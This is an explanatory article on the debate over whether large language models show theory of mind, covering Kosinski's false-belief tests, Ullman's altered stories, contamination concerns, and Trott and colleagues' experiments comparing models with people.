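# Sean Trott on Michal Kosinski's claim that theory of mind emerged in large language models

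## Kosinski's claim and the test behind it

Sean Trott is a cognitive scientist who studies how people and large language models handle language. He is an assistant professor of psychology at Rutgers University–Newark, where he directs the Language, Cognition, and Computation Lab. He thinks the models' results on psychologists' tests of belief reasoning are real and interesting but do not settle whether the models attribute beliefs to anyone. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) call the models "surprisingly capable" on such tests but describe their performance as brittle. They leave open whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a machine.

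The dispute began in February 2023, when Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, argued that theory of mind may have arisen, unplanned, in OpenAI's GPT models. In September 2022, Trott and his colleagues had posted a study in which GPT-3's answers shifted with what a character knew, though less than people's did. The models in the original dispute date from 2018 to 2023. Much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the older models' scores now matter mainly for the argument Kosinski built on them.

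### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Children usually show it around age four or five. Psychologists most often test for it with a false-belief task, which asks what a character will think or do when the character's belief differs from the facts. This mismatch is essential because if a character named Sam were right about what is in a bag, a child could answer a question about Sam by reporting the bag's contents, without considering Sam at all.

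The task has two common forms. In an unexpected-contents task, a container holds something other than what its label says. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) gives the example of a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label but cannot see inside. Anyone following the story knows the bag contains popcorn, but should see that Sam will expect chocolate. In an unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while a character is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves it to a box. When John comes home to play with the cat, he should look in the basket, where he left it.

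A language model can take this test because it can read any passage and give a probability for each word that could follow. Lee and Trott explain in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* that engineers train such a model to predict the next word in ordinary writing. Given "I like my coffee with cream and", for example, it should give "sugar" a high probability. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal weights (175 billion of them in the largest version of GPT-3), then repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

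The tester gives the model a story and the beginning of a sentence, then treats the model's next word as the answer. After the popcorn story, Kosinski added "She believes that the bag is full of". Davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in November 2022, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "popcorn" 0%.

A single correct answer is weak evidence, so Kosinski added several checks. To test whether the model understood what was in the bag, he used a separate prompt in which Sam opens it and looks inside. The model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. He also worried that the word "believes" might itself hint that the belief is wrong, so a third prompt avoided it, saying instead that Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating something. The model gave the correct answer, "chocolate", 82% and "popcorn" 14%, a narrower margin than with "believes". He reset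 the model between prompts so that one answer could not influence the next. Then he swapped the two words throughout the story and repeated all three prompts. He counted a task as solved only if all six answers were right, which would happen about once in 64 tries if the model chose between the two words at random.

Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 new tasks of each form, so that the model could not have seen the same stories in training. The popcorn story mentions both foods equally often, to stop a model from succeeding by picking the more frequent word. Kosinski also shuffled the words of his example stories into 10,000 random orders, and davinci-003 solved only 11% of the shuffled versions of the cat story.

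In the most telling check in the February paper, Kosinski fed the model the cat story one sentence at a time and tracked the probability that John would search the basket. He added a passage in which Mark moves the cat while John is looking. The probability was 80% after John put the cat in the basket, fell to 10% when Mark moved it in front of him, and rose again when John put it back. It stayed up when Mark moved the cat a second time, while John was away. A crude rule such as "people look where they last put things" would have failed at Mark's first move. This is only one story, though, so the general claim depends on the scores across all the stories.

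### The case for an unplanned ability

Kosinski had tried stories like the popcorn one on early GPT models, but they did badly and he put the project aside. Gilson (2023) reports in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* that Kosinski returned to it in January 2023 and found that the newest release "suddenly" got the tasks right. In his March 2023 revision, GPT-1 and GPT-2 failed the tasks. The first GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them, which he compared with the performance of children aged three and a half. The January 2022 version solved about 70%, like six-year-olds, and the November 2022 version about 90%, like seven-year-olds. The newly released GPT-4 solved 95%.

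Kosinski argued that the ability had most likely arisen by itself as a by-product of better language skill. He saw no sign that anyone at OpenAI had built it in, and no research showing that anyone knew how to. The scores also rose as the models got better at language.

Kosinski had reasons to think this more plausible than it sounds. Neural networks had already learned skills no one planned for. Those trained on images had learned to count, and those trained to predict the next word had learned some arithmetic and translation. Training on language also seemed likely to produce theory of mind, because people constantly write about what others think, want and wrongly believe. To sensibly continue his example sentence, "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a writer has to keep track of three people's states of mind and remember that Akasha may not be happy. In humans,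 language and theory of mind also seem to develop together. People who get very little exposure to language as children acquire theory of mind late, and children who take part in more family discussion tend to be better at it.

Kosinski later put the underlying idea more generally in an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*. He said that what people write depends on their reasoning, personality and emotions as well as on grammar, so a system that predicts the writing well must model those processes too. He therefore regards language models as, in essence, models of the human mind. He replied to the objection that they only recognise patterns by saying that the same might be true of human intelligence.

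This is a serious argument, and it explains why next-word prediction could produce an ability so far from its apparent purpose. But it doesn't show that a model must track beliefs to predict well. Training rewards whatever gets the next word right, whether that is tracking Sam's beliefs or using a simpler pattern in the text that points to the same word, and the argument gives no way to determine which the model is doing. The higher scores of larger models don't settle the question either, because those models improved at most language tasks, including ones that have nothing to do with other minds. The claim therefore depends on whether simpler patterns are enough to answer the questions about the stories, and the first version of the test left a lot of room for that.

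### How the test and the claim changed

Every story in the early versions was a false-belief story. Swapping "popcorn" and "chocolate" changed the correct word, but Sam was still mistaken. A model that followed the rule "the character is always wrong" could have answered all six questions in every task correctly without considering what Sam had seen or read. Within weeks, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made a related point by showing that small changes to the stories made davinci-003 fail.

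The remedy is a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the facts. The August 2023 version of Kosinski's *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* added three of these controls to each task. In the first control for the cat story, John is still in the room when Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box. In the second, John is away, but Mark phones to tell him about the move and John believes him. In both cases John should look in the box. In the third, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back, so John should look in the basket.

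Each task had eight stories, made up of a false-belief story, its three controls and reversed versions of all four. According to a later revision of the paper, each story had two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character, and the model had to get all 16 right. A model choosing randomly between two words would succeed about once in 65,000 tries, and one that always answered as if the character was wrong would fail every time. Kosinski also removed the word "believes" from the examples. In the popcorn story, Sam now calls a friend to say what is in the bag she has found.

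| Version | Stories per task | GPT-3 davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Kosinski's comparison for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2 | 93% | not yet released | nine-year-olds |
| March 2023 | 2 | about 90% | 95% | none for GPT-4; seven-year-olds for davinci-003 |
| August 2023 (abstract) | 8 | 35% | 90% | seven-year-olds |
| November 2024 | 8 | 20% | 75% | six-year-olds |

The last row comes from *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski reworded the stories on reviewers' advice, and from 60% to 20% when he added the controls. So on two thirds of the tasks whose false-belief stories it still passed, the model made at least one mistake when the controls introduced the possibility that the character knew the truth. Its original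 score had started the discussion, but the comparison with nine-year-olds no longer held once Kosinski improved the test.

GPT-4's score fell 20 points after the same changes, to 75% (plus or minus about nine points). It solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. No rule as simple as "the character is always wrong" can produce that result, so if GPT-4 used a shortcut, it must have been a much subtler one.

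Kosinski also saw the close match between scores on the two forms of the task, which correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, as a sign that a single ability lay behind both. It would be wrong to rely on this inference.

 

The inference drawn from the correlation between the two forms is weak. At least five of the models scored zero on both forms, and scores on any two tests that larger models do better on will correlate strongly across a set that runs from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

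The comparisons with children also give only a rough sense of scale. Kosinski equated a score of 70% with the performance of seven-year-olds in February 2023 and of six-year-olds in March, though the model had not changed. For the later versions he took his reference ages from a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children, but he noted that studies of people seldom use scoring as strict as his. A child who had to answer 16 questions without a mistake would probably look younger too.

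Kosinski's wording became more careful as the test did, though the change was smaller than the titles suggest. In the February 2023 abstract, he already wrote only that a "ToM-like ability" "may have" emerged. He went further in the body of the paper, writing that the results, while calling for caution, suggest that recent models "possess the ability to impute unobservable mental states to others". By August he was calling the emergence of theory of mind an "intriguing possibility". The journal abstract keeps that phrase, returns to "ToM-like ability" and presents the idea as one interpretation among several. The journal article's title makes no claim about emergence.

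In the revised text, Kosinski considers three explanations for the models' answers. The models may have recalled the endings of similar stories from their training data; they may have used language patterns that hint at the answer, or been lucky; or they may have tracked what the characters believed. He grants that the first two probably account for some of the answers but doubts that they account for all, because a model would still have to adapt a remembered ending to eight slightly different stories.

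Kosinski also responds to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering Chinese messages by following written instructions. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands none either. Kosinski agrees about the man but compares him to a single neuron. If a tiny room of this kind replaced each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain and did the same job, he argues, the whole brain would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind, although no operator inside it did. The ability must therefore appear somewhere between one such neuron and a complete brain. If he is right, a language model could have theory of mind even though its parts are simple. But the thought experiment can't show whether GPT-4 had passed the point where the ability appears, and Kosinski leaves that question to the reader.

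Kosinski did not give up his challenge to psychologists. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe it as a controversial dichotomy in which either theory of mind emerged in the models or the classic tests do not measure it in people. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to the journal version, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the controls but ask for more work to rule out rival explanations, such as associative learning, one at a time and to build a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers on animal minds have learned to do.

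## Ullman's altered stories and the contamination objection

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, rewrote each of Kosinski's two example stories, about the popcorn bag and the cat, in four ways. Each rewrite kept most of the wording but changed what the character had reason to believe, so a reader following the character's beliefs would change their answer. Ullman gave the new stories to davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5, because it had done best in Kosinski's February paper. The model mostly kept giving the old answers.

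### Eight small changes

In the simplest rewrite, the popcorn bag is transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". The bag is still labeled "chocolate", and Sam still reads the label. The right answer is now popcorn, because Sam can see it. When Ullman asked the model to continue "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. With the original bag, which Sam could not see into, the model gave "chocolate" 99%, so the change made almost no difference.

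On Kosinski's prompt about what Sam loves eating, the model did assign "popcorn" a higher probability than "chocolate", 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure on this prompt too, but he later found that a stray second space before one of the sentences had made "chocolate" the likelier word. The result is weak evidence for either side because an extra space can reverse it.

The table shows the probability of the wrong word for each of the eight stories. The belief question is about what the character thinks. The second question is about what Sam loves eating, or where John or Mark will look for the cat.

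| Change to the story | What the character should think | Wrong word, belief question | Wrong word, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to think chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam the truth, and she believes it | popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% | 63% |
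| The cat's containers are transparent | in the box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | on the box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | in the box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | in the box | 99% | 54% |

Davinci-003 preferred the wrong word in 15 of the 16 answers. Its answers about Mark are the hardest to explain away because the question requires no knowledge of glass or labels. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should look for it there. Ullman included this question to catch a model that had been trained on so many stories of this kind that it predicted every character would look in the wrong place.

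Some of the other stories are less clear tests. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect popcorn either, so neither word is right. Ullman also kept the line that says John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even in the version where Mark has phoned to tell him. A careful reader might take that line as a hint that John still doesn't know.

### How much a failure should count

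Ullman used only eight stories, compared with Kosinski's 40 tasks, and he expected people to dismiss them as outliers. In reply, he gave the example of a machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, and then fails completely at 213 × 261. It would be a mistake to average the results and call the machine more than 99% successful, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. A general method would work for larger numbers too. Ullman thinks failures on altered stories should count in the same way. He also wants researchers to start from a strong presumption that a machine has no theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none, even in the wind.

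In the revised *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two tasks out of 40 and written eight stories that the model failed. He argued that finding some white swans doesn't prove there are no black ones or show how common each colour is. Kosinski has a point about the numbers, because Ullman writes that he does not list every case he tried, so readers can't tell how many altered stories the model got right.

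But Ullman was asking how the model arrived at its right answers, not estimating its success rate, and for that purpose one well-chosen failure can be more informative than a hundred passes. Kosinski applies the same principle within each task in his stricter scoring, where one wrong answer cancels 15 right ones. In one of the controls he added, which is very close to one of Ullman's stories, a cousin phones Sam to say that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label. GPT-4 passed this control, with "popcorn" at 99.6%. Davinci-003's score fell steeply once the controls counted, about as Ullman's results would lead one to expect.

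The arithmetic example works because 213 × 261 requires only multiplication, whereas an altered story may also require other knowledge. Kosinski mentions an intelligence-test question that underprivileged children got wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was, and he suggests that davinci-003 may not have understood transparency. That might explain davinci-003's failures on the two stories with transparent containers, and perhaps on the one in which the cat sits on the box, but not its failure on the story in which Sam writes the false label herself.

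Ullman also assumed that people would find his changes trivial. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) pointed out in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that he had not tested the changes on people or on a larger set of stories. Other researchers have now done both.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested GPT models and 757 people on stories with Ullman's kinds of alteration. Both groups made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories. On the altered stories, the models again did badly, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. The researchers could not tell whether those who failed were sticking to a familiar script or overlooking physical details such as transparency.

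This is a problem for Ullman's argument, because no one would conclude that the adults in the study lack theory of mind. Failing an altered story therefore can't be enough to show that a model lacks it. Ullman has since accepted much of this. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, he, Hu and Sosa grant that altered stories make demands that have nothing to do with beliefs, and they recommend measuring how people do instead of assuming they will be perfect. They add that the models did significantly worse than the people. That difference still needs an explanation, and the human results don't undermine that part of Ullman's case.

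The larger set of stories came from Shapira and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time when the mislabelled container was transparent. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, repeated the test with 14 stories, asking about each one 20 times, and both models were right about 20% of the time. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so the models were strongly biased towards the label.

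Pi and colleagues then added a few words at a time to find out where the models went wrong. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion, at least for these models. Saying that the character looked at the container after reading the label raised GPT-4's score to 40%. When the story said that she looked and recognised what was inside, GPT-4 scored 90%, but GPT-3.5 scored only 54%. When she instead recognised what the label said, GPT-4 scored 27%, so the extra length did not cause the improvement.

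The researchers conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns but had something less robust than human theory of mind. Knowing that people recognise what they look at is arguably part of having a theory of mind. The result can also be read less generously, because a sentence saying that the character recognises the contents practically states what she knows, so the model only has to connect that with what she loves eating.

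### What the models may have seen before

In their July 2023 primer, Trott and the journalist Timothy Lee wrote that small changes to the stories had made GPT-3 do much worse, and that flaws in the test might explain its successes. They called this a "clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Even so, they wrote that GPT-3's near-human performance on several of these tests "would have been unthinkable just a few years ago". They thought consistent success would be an important result whether or not a model understands language exactly as people do, as long as researchers had ruled out confounds, such as the test questions appearing in the model's training data.

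That condition is hard to meet because test material can get into training in several ways. The simplest is for the training data to include the exact story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for GPT-4, whose training data probably included the older sets of theory-of-mind questions. Newly written stories rule this out if the model's training ended before anyone could have added them. Strachan and colleagues wrote new false-belief stories with the same logic as the published ones, and the models did almost perfectly on those too, so memorised wording can't be the main reason for their high scores on the ordinary task.

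A model trained on many stories about objects moved in someone's absence could supply the usual ending to a story with new names and objects without working out what anyone believes. A better check is to change the plot so that the usual ending is wrong, as Ullman's alterations and Kosinski's true-belief controls do.

Kosinski does not consider familiar plots a flaw in his test, because he thinks models learn theory of mind from such stories. This is a fair reply, but it makes the altered stories more important, since they can help distinguish a model that has learned about beliefs from one that has learned how such stories usually end.

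Finally, engineers may train a model on the failures that researchers publish. In 2023, Ullman declined to provide a systematic way of generating altered stories because a model could learn to pass them without learning to reason about beliefs, and he apologised in a footnote for the ones he had printed. He, Hu and Sosa later named the problem "training away", which they define as updating a model on particular cases after someone has shown that it fails them, without fundamentally changing how it works. They compare it to a multiplication program that adds every problem it misses to a lookup table, so that its score keeps rising but it never learns to multiply.

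Writing new stories only partly solves the problem of companies training their models on published failures. If a model has trained on Ullman's story about a transparent bag, a new story about a transparent jar tests it on the same twist. Once a researcher sends the new story to a company's model, the company may use that in later training too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same after release. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell whether a better score comes from better reasoning or from training on the test. They also can't assume that the model's reasoning hasn't improved, since training on enough varied failures might teach it the general principle.

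### How newer models do

By early 2026, most of Ullman's alterations no longer caused models much trouble. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories following his principles, in case the models had been trained on the originals. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on these stories, all models that can write out a chain of reasoning before answering. An answer earned full marks only if the reasoning was also right.

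In the mislabelled-container story, the four models averaged 94% when the container was transparent, 81% when the character could not use the label, 94% when a friend had told the character the truth, and 88% when the character had written the label. In the moved-object story, all four scored 100% when one character had told the other about the move. The published scores leave out the question about the person who moved the object, which had been one of davinci-003's clearest failures.

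The models still did poorly on two alterations. When the containers in the moved-object story were transparent, GPT-5 earned half marks and the others none. When the object was on the furniture instead of inside it, every model scored zero. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude's written reasoning labeled this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, without mentioning that Adu might see the flower on entering the room. The familiar plot seems to have produced the answer, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what led to its answer.

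De Haan and colleagues think these stories require a mental picture of the scene, which people form without noticing. That may partly explain the models' errors, but the same models did well with a transparent container when the story was about a misleading label. The wording may also matter. Ullman states in his original bag story that you can see inside, while in his cat story he mentions a glass chest and a plastic box and leaves the reader to infer what can be seen. People might also make mistakes on these stories. It isn't absurd to answer that Adu will first look where he left the flower, and De Haan and colleagues did not test people on their new stories.

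The pattern of failures also makes it less likely that the improvement came from training on Ullman's list. All eight of his alterations had been public since 2023, so if companies had trained their models thoroughly on them, the stories with transparent boxes and objects left in plain view should have become easy too. Those stories were still hard, though training on the list may have had some influence.

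Reasoning before answering helped Claude, which scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off on the five alterations that the models mostly passed. De Haan and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, and doubt that it adds a new kind of theory of mind. They had only two questions for each alteration, so the figures are rough. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested and may no longer fail where those did.

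Reasoning can also push a model towards the wrong answer. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Kim and colleagues (2025) obtained from slightly older models on a large set of reworded moved-object stories. As OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on false-belief questions, where the character is mistaken, rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score on true-belief questions, where the character knows the facts, fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. A test made up only of false-belief stories, like Kosinski's first one, would have shown the improvement and missed the decline. OpenAI's o1 improved on true-belief questions with more effort, but only from 37% to 49%.

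## What Trott's own experiments found

Kosinski wanted to know whether language models had acquired theory of mind, whereas Trott and four colleagues had started by asking how much of the human ability to reason about beliefs could be learned from language alone. They published the revised version of their September 2022 study in July 2023.

Some psychologists think people evolved theory of mind, and others think children learn it from social life. According to the language exposure hypothesis, people learn to reason about beliefs at least partly from the language they hear. In *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) mention two ways this might work. Verbs such as "know" and "believe" draw attention to states that no one can see, and sentences like "Sarah believes that X" give people a way to represent someone else's thought.

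Nobody can raise a child on text alone, but a language model comes close to learning that way. It has no body or social life, which is why the team's summary on the Cognitive Science Society's blog calls language models "ideal guinea pigs" for this question. If a model passes a false-belief task, language contains enough information to produce that behaviour, though children might develop it in another way.

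### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

The team wrote new unexpected-transfer stories so that GPT-3 could not have seen them. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David then comes back, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The correct completion is "garage".

The team varied four things in each of 12 stories. Each had two settings, which gave 16 versions per story and 192 passages in total. The most important was what the character knew. In half the versions David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so he should expect to find it in the fridge. These are true-belief controls, which Kosinski's first tests lacked.

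The team also varied the final sentence, which mentions either a belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or only an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). Finally, they varied which location the story mentions first and which it mentions last. Every passage mentions each location twice, so a model can't do better than 50% by picking the first, last or most frequently mentioned one.

For comparison, 1,156 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, each read one passage and typed the missing word on the next page. They then answered two questions about where the object really was at the start and at the end. The team excluded 13 people who were not native English speakers, 513 who got at least one of those questions wrong, and 17 who had completed the story with some other word, leaving 613 participants.

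For GPT-3, the team compared the probabilities of the two locations using log-odds, the logarithm of the start location's probability minus the logarithm of the end location's. A positive number means that the model assigned the start location a higher probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "garage" a probability of 40% and "fridge" 10% when David is away. "Garage" is four times as likely, so the log-odds are 2 (using base-2 logarithms). When David watches the move, the model gives "garage" 30% and "fridge" 15%, so the log-odds fall to 1. The model's answer when David watches is wrong, because it still gives "garage" the higher probability, but its predictions did depend on what he knew. A model can be sensitive to a character's knowledge in this sense and still get many answers wrong.

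### What GPT-3 did and did not explain

The team mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. It gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages, while people were right 82.7% of the time. The model's log-odds were reliably higher when the character had not seen the move.

The team then tested whether people might be answering with the same statistical patterns that GPT-3 had learned. They predicted people's answers from GPT-3's log-odds for each passage, then checked whether adding the character's knowledge state improved the predictions. If people used only those patterns, the log-odds would already reflect whether David saw the move, and adding that information would not help. It helped a lot (χ²(1) = 30.4). This statistic measures how much the predictions improved, and chance alone would push it above 11 less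 than once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues report 31.7 for the effect of knowledge state before accounting for GPT-3's predictions, so accounting for them hardly weakened the effect.

The second test compares GPT-3 with people passage by passage. It suggests that people's answers depended on the character's knowledge in a way that GPT-3's predictions did not capture. This result matters more than the eight-point gap in accuracy, because a slightly better model could close that gap and still get different stories right from the ones people do.

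This result doesn't show that people draw on something other than language, though. If GPT-3 captured the patterns in language poorly, knowledge state would still improve the predictions even if people relied on those patterns alone. The team therefore limited their conclusion to language statistics as GPT-3 had learned them.

### Weak points in the study

The accuracy gap depends on whom the team excluded. When they kept the people who had failed the attention questions, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Excluding people who can't say where the wine was is reasonable, since many of them were probably not reading. But the questions also select for people who are good at following stories, and GPT-3 faced no such filter. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attention checks can inflate human scores. They also point out that people had a disadvantage, because they could not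 look back at the passage when they answered, while GPT-3 had all of it available.

The published counts for the separate conditions add up to 630 people instead of 613. The difference of 17 matches the number of people who typed some other word, so the team probably counted the conditions before excluding those people. This would not change the conclusions.

A more serious difficulty is that GPT-3 was trained on far more language than a child hears. Children hear an estimated 3 to 11 million words a year, or at most about 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3's training text ran to more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many. Its success therefore doesn't show that a child hears enough language to learn the same thing. It is more informative that GPT-3 still did worse than people despite having so much more text. However, children may learn more from each word because they also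 see what the speakers are doing.

Finally, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on examples of following instructions as well as on ordinary text, and has not said exactly what those examples contained. The untuned model of the same size, davinci, scored 60.4%, and the smallest models did no better than chance. The much less impressive 60.4% was the fairer figure for a claim about language alone.

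### The same stories on open models

OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-002, so nobody can repeat the original test on it. In 2026, Trott and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 41 models whose weights anyone can download, and compared their answers with the same 613 human answers. The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. Its version without instruction tuning was also among the top performers, so the higher figure doesn't depend on OpenAI's undisclosed tuning data.

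Most of the models did much worse. The average score was 56.4%, and only 14 of the 41 were reliably sensitive to the character's knowledge state. Size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy. A tenfold increase in parameters added about eight points. A separate set of larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, and all of them were sensitive to knowledge state.

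None of the models accounted for the human results, since knowledge state still improved the predictions of people's answers in every case. The model that matched people best explained only 26% of the variation in their answers from passage to passage. These findings make it less likely that the original result was a quirk of GPT-3, although all these models may share the same limitations. The researchers left out the strongest closed models because too little is known about their training. Their results are therefore evidence about what a model can learn from text and don't show how well the best current systems would do.

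Open models also make it easier to check for contamination. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) searched for the passages in the training data of OLMo 2 and its successor. They found no copies in the data for the later tuning stages. For the much larger collection of web pages, they checked known links to the study's online files, and the saved pages did not include the passages. The search was not exhaustive, but it is much better evidence than anyone can get for a closed model.

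### The effect of the word "thinks"

Kosinski had worried that the word "believes" might hint that a belief is wrong. Trott could measure this kind of hint because half of his passages end with "thinks" and half with an action. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" shifted both people's and models' responses towards the start location, as if the character were mistaken. One explanation is that a speaker who knew the wine was in the fridge would normally say that David "knows" it is there, so "thinks" weakly implies that he is wrong.

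The effect of "thinks" in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, but the effect of a character's knowledge state was larger in people than in any model. Language statistics could therefore explain why people respond to "thinks" as they do, but the ones these models learned can't fully explain how people respond to what a character has seen.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on the passages and found that larger ones did better when the character was mistaken but worse when the character knew the truth. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of OLMo 2 after main training, before any tuning.

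| Parameters | Mistaken, "goes to get" | Mistaken, "thinks" | Knows the truth, "goes to get" | Knows the truth, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the start location in 94% of the stories where the character was mistaken. But it also did so in 81% of those where the character knew the truth, and so was right in only 19% of them, which suggests it was mostly responding to the verb. After "goes to get", it chose the start location 54% of the time when the character was mistaken and 10% when the character knew the truth. That 44-point difference is better evidence that the model was sensitive to what the character knew. For the largest model, the difference was 58 points.

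The researchers also altered the internal activity of a tuned 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They measured how that activity differed between "thinks" and "goes to get" passages, then added the difference while the model processed "goes to get" passages. The model became more accurate when the character was mistaken and less accurate when the character knew the truth, much as if the passages had used "thinks". This is good evidence that the model's representation of the verb helped cause its answers.

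In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same passages to copies of OLMo 2 and the older Pythia models saved at different points in training. The Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, also stayed at chance, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models improved, and only late in training. To improve, a model apparently needs to be large and to be trained on far more text than any person will ever encounter.

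They also asked the 13-billion-parameter model simpler questions about the stories. It learned to report where the object was at the start and end, and who had moved it, before it did well on the belief questions. One would expect this order if it used the facts of the story to work out the beliefs. But it couldn't reliably say who had put the object in its first location. And when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it tended to rate "garage" as more likely than "fridge", although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. Davinci-003 had made the same kind of mistake about Mark and the cat in Ullman's test. Rivière and colleagues conclude that language was not enough to produce robust reasoning about beliefs in these models.

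### Beyond false beliefs

A false-belief task covers only a small part of theory of mind. Jones and colleagues therefore built EPITOME, a set of six tasks that psychologists had used on people or that closely followed such tasks. They gave people and text-davinci-002 the same materials. The human averages in the paper's text and table differ by up to three points, and those given here are from the text.

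| Task | What it asks | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | where a character will look for a moved object | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | who knows what about whose thoughts | 73% | 85% |
| Short story | what the characters in a Hemingway story feel and why | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | why someone said something not literally true | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | whether a remark is a request | 50% | 62% |
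| Scalar implicature, first version | what "some" implies, given what the speaker has seen | 25% | 56% |
| Scalar implicature, second version | the same, with exact numbers | 45% | 72% |

GPT-3 did best relative to people on Ernest Hemingway's *The End of Something*, in which a couple break up without saying much about their feelings. Two people marked the human answers, and a research assistant who did not know that any answers came from a machine marked GPT-3's. GPT-3 scored higher than 73% of the participants, though its lead over the human average was not statistically significant. It also got every ordinary comprehension question right. The 55 people who did the same averaged 57% on the questions about feelings, and GPT-3 scored in the middle of that group. Good reading comprehension may therefore explain its result.

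GPT-3 explained the strange stories, which involve things like sarcasm and white lies, about as well as people did. Its score on indirect requests was not significantly different from people's either, but this comparison is misleading. In these passages someone makes a remark such as "it's cold in here", which could be a request to turn on the heater but probably isn't if the speaker knows the heater is broken. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew, so it was right exactly half the time. People were less likely to hear a request when the speaker knew about the problem.

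GPT-3 was furthest behind people on scalar implicature. In one story, David has ordered three pizzas and says that some of them have cheese in the crust. If he has looked at all three, "some" suggests "not all". If he has looked at only two, the third might have it too. GPT-3 often failed to infer "not all" when David had looked at all three. People also did poorly on the first version of this task, perhaps because "some" could refer either to the pizzas David had checked or to all three. On the second version, people followed the expected pattern but GPT-3 did not. Larger models did no better on the second version or on indirect requests, but scores rose with model size on the other tasks for which the researchers report a trend.

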